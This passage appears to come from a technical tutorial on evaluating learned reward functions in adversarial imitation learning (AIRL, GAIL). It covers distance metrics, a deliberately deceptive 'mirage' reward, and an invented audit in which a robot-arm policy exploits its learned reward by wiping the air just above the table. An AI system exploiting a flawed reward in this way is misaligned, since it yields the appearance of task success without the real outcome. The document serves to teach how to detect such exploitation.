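| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | – | −5.6 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −5.4 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −5.1 | −30.7 |
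| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | – | −30.4 |

The AIRL policies did about as well as policies trained on the true reward, so their scores gave no sign that the learned rewards were flawed. But new policies trained on AIRL's frozen rewards failed. For AIRL with states and actions, the distance of 0.776 corresponds to a correlation of about −0.2, so on random moves the learned reward tended to rise where the true one fell.

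Gleave and colleagues designed the "mirage" reward to make their own method fail. It equals the true reward except near one remote spot, where it is higher than the reward at the goal. Random moves rarely reach that spot and expert moves never do, so the difference shows up only in a mixture of the two.

They also prove that a small distance limits how much return a policy can lose by optimizing the wrong reward, but the bound is loose. If every true reward is +1 or −1, the bound excludes no possible loss once the distance reaches 1/8, even with the best possible sample. The distances for both AIRL rewards are far above that.

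The distance is of little use for GAIL's reward, which becomes constant when the policy matches the expert, so its correlation with any other reward is undefined. Without a true reward, a designer could measure the distance between AIRL rewards from separate runs. Gleave and colleagues argue that a reward is more likely to be correct if several different methods produce it. Agreement between runs that use the same demonstrations and inputs is weaker evidence, because those runs can make the same mistake.

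### An invented audit

In an invented example, a simulated robot arm learns to wipe a table with a cloth in fixed-length episodes. The discriminator receives joint positions and velocities and is trained with a gradient penalty on its logit. Training looks stable: the discriminator's loss is 0.68, and its output D averages 0.48 on the policy's samples. The simulator does not model dirt, so the designer cannot measure success directly and starts with the first four checks.

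| Check | Result | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out demonstrations | Average D of 0.52, against 0.53 for training demonstrations | No sign of memorization |
| Simple statistics | 12 strokes per episode for both; hand speed 0.21 m/s, expert 0.20 m/s | Close match |
| Constant reward | 1 stroke per episode | The policy learned the strokes from the discriminator |
| Fresh discriminator with a contact sensor added | AUC of 0.96 | Large difference, to be explained |

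The designer looks at the new input and finds that the cloth touches the table in 98% of the expert's steps but only 6% of the policy's. This difference alone accounts for an AUC of 0.96. The policy wipes the air about 5 mm above the table, where no friction disturbs its strokes. If the hand's height varies by 10 cm, the logit can change by at most 0.05 over those 5 mm under a slope limit of 1. A fresh discriminator without the contact sensor gives an AUC of 0.55, which the designer would have accepted.

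The remedy is to add contact to the discriminator's inputs and retrain. Contact is then no longer an independent measure, so the next audit needs another one, such as how hard the cloth presses on the table. Otherwise the policy could learn to touch the table too lightly to clean it, and the audit would not detect this.

### Why passing every check is not proof

All seven checks depend on the behaviour the designer samples. If a policy exploits its reward in one episode out of 1,000, a test of 300 episodes will miss it 74% of the time. Retraining on the frozen reward searches more widely, but a different random start or a stronger learning algorithm might find an exploit that the first attempt missed.

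The results also hold only for the tested environment. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a reward network for a simple grid world that closely matched the true reward on familiar transitions but had learned a different rule. Adding a second goal distorted the network's outputs, although a policy trained on them still did well. In another altered version, the learned reward would have led the agent to an object that destroyed the goal, giving a true return of zero.

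Passing the checks is even weaker evidence when the designer audits many policies. Suppose an exploiting policy has a 20% chance of passing all the checks by luck. If the designer trains ten such policies and keeps any that passes, the chance of accepting at least one is 89%. The designer should therefore record how many runs failed and reserve one outcome measure for testing only the final policy.
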